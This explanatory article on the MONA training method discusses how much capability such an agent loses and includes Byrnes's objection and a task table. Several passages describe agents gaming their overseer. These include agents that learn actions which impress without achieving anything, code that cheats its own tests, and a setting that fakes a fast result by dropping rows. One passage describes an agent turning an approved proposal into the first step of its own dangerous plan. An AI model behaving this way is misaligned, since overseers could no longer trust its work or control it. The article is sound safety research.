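A reader commenting on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested comparing an agent trained on an overseer model's approval with the overseer model choosing the actions itself. The training is worthwhile only if the agent finds useful actions that the overseer wouldn't have thought of, but the agent might instead copy the overseer's choices or learn actions that impress the overseer and achieve nothing.

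One author thought the experiments showed the last result, because real performance rose during training in both language-model tasks. But he acknowledged that the agents also learned from whether their code passed the tests and whether their loan decisions were correct. In the programming task, the agent had instructions to be a bad programmer and the overseer didn't, so the agent started out behind its overseer. The experiments show that a MONA agent can improve, but they don't show an agent surpassing its overseer by learning from approval alone.

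Lindner thinks such an agent could become clearly better than people and good enough to, for example, automate AI alignment research, with far less risk. He doesn't claim that it would match the best possible result of training on outcomes. He said that approval partly offset this loss in some experiments by helping the agent find good first steps early, so it spent more of its training exploring from promising situations. Myopic training also saves some computation, but he expected collecting approval to take more resources than this saves.

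### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes is much more pessimistic about capability in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). He thinks that by the time AI systems are powerful enough for alignment to really matter, this kind of training will severely limit what they can do, possibly so much that such an AI "just plain can't do anything of significance". He holds this view more strongly than his other complaint, that the method wouldn't make any of the routes to safe AI much easier.

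He says the view depends on his expectations about future AI. He expects systems that learn the way a human brain does over a lifetime, by planning with a learned model of the world and reinforcing what works. He warns that the conclusion may not apply to language models.

His own example helps explain why the two cases might differ. An AI is designing a cheaper lidar sensor for cars. It thinks privately, then proposes a step such as sending an email. People check a small sample of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and each check trains the AI only on the thinking that led to that proposal. If a prototype fails six months later, the AI can read about the failure and respond to it, but no training signal connects the failure to the design choice that caused it. An AI that depends on such signals for most of its skill might never become a better engineer than the people who check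 it. A language model starts with much engineering knowledge from text, so it should lose less.

An agent that follows its overseer can also gain capability from its private thinking. In Byrnes's version, the AI can brainstorm for five hours in ways that nobody understands, as long as it can't affect the outside world meanwhile. Training rewards whatever thinking produces good proposals, so the AI can become much better than its overseer at planning within a single step.

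But Byrnes also points out that this thinking teaches the agent to plan ahead, set itself goals, invent strategies and predict how the checkers will react to each proposal. He worries that the agent would then have most of what it needs to use a proposal as the first move in a dangerous plan of its own. A developer who makes up for weak approval by giving the agent more time to think therefore gives up some of the safety that the approval was supposed to provide.

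Byrnes's later exchange with Shah about MONA didn't discuss the loss in capability. Lindner's argument about research proposals comes closest to addressing it. Nobody has tested either view on a long, realistic task. The MONA researchers tried more complex settings at first, but language-model agents of the time explored too poorly for any kind of reinforcement learning to work well. Lindner expects this to be much easier now.

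### Which tasks lose most

The agent should lose the most capability where trustworthy outcomes are plentiful and easy to collect, and where the best actions look wrong to experts. It should lose the least where an overseer can see the purpose of each step, or where there are no outcomes to learn from. The table gives rough expectations based on these arguments, not measured results.

| Task | Expected loss | Reason |
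|---|---|---|
| Playing Go at the highest level | Very large | Exact results, about 100 decisions a game and strong moves that look odd |
| Making a program run faster, with a timer the agent can't touch | Large | Every attempt gives a reliable number, and experts often guess wrongly about speed |
| Planning research | Moderate | Good ideas are easier to recognise than to have, but results come late |
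| Solving school mathematics | Small | Judges can check most steps |
| Booking a restaurant table | Very small | The overseer knows what each click is for |
| Advising on policy over several decades | None | No outcomes arrive in time to train on |
| Writing code to pass one's own tests | Probably a gain | The measured outcome rewards cheating |

Ought also lists long-range forecasting and theoretical research among the tasks without accessible outcomes, where an outcome-free judge isn't competing with a better-informed one.

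The capability loss depends on the number of steps in a task as well as its subject. Errors can build up over a long task even if the overseer understands each step fairly well, so the agent may lose more on a week of office work than on an hour of it. The loss could be smaller if the agent can notice and correct its mistakes, as in Shah's restaurant-booking example.

An agent can also recover some capability by experimenting during the task. An overseer who doesn't know which of ten database settings is fastest can still approve a plan to try all ten and keep the best one. The agent sees the timings before it chooses, so it finds the right setting without any reward passing back to earlier actions. This doesn't teach it to guess better next time, and the method only works if a task is short enough to allow many attempts.

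This is a sensible way to reduce the loss when the measurement is hard to fake. Otherwise it brings back the problem of Filan's opaque optimizer. If one of the ten settings makes the database report finish quickly by leaving out half the rows, the agent will choose it.
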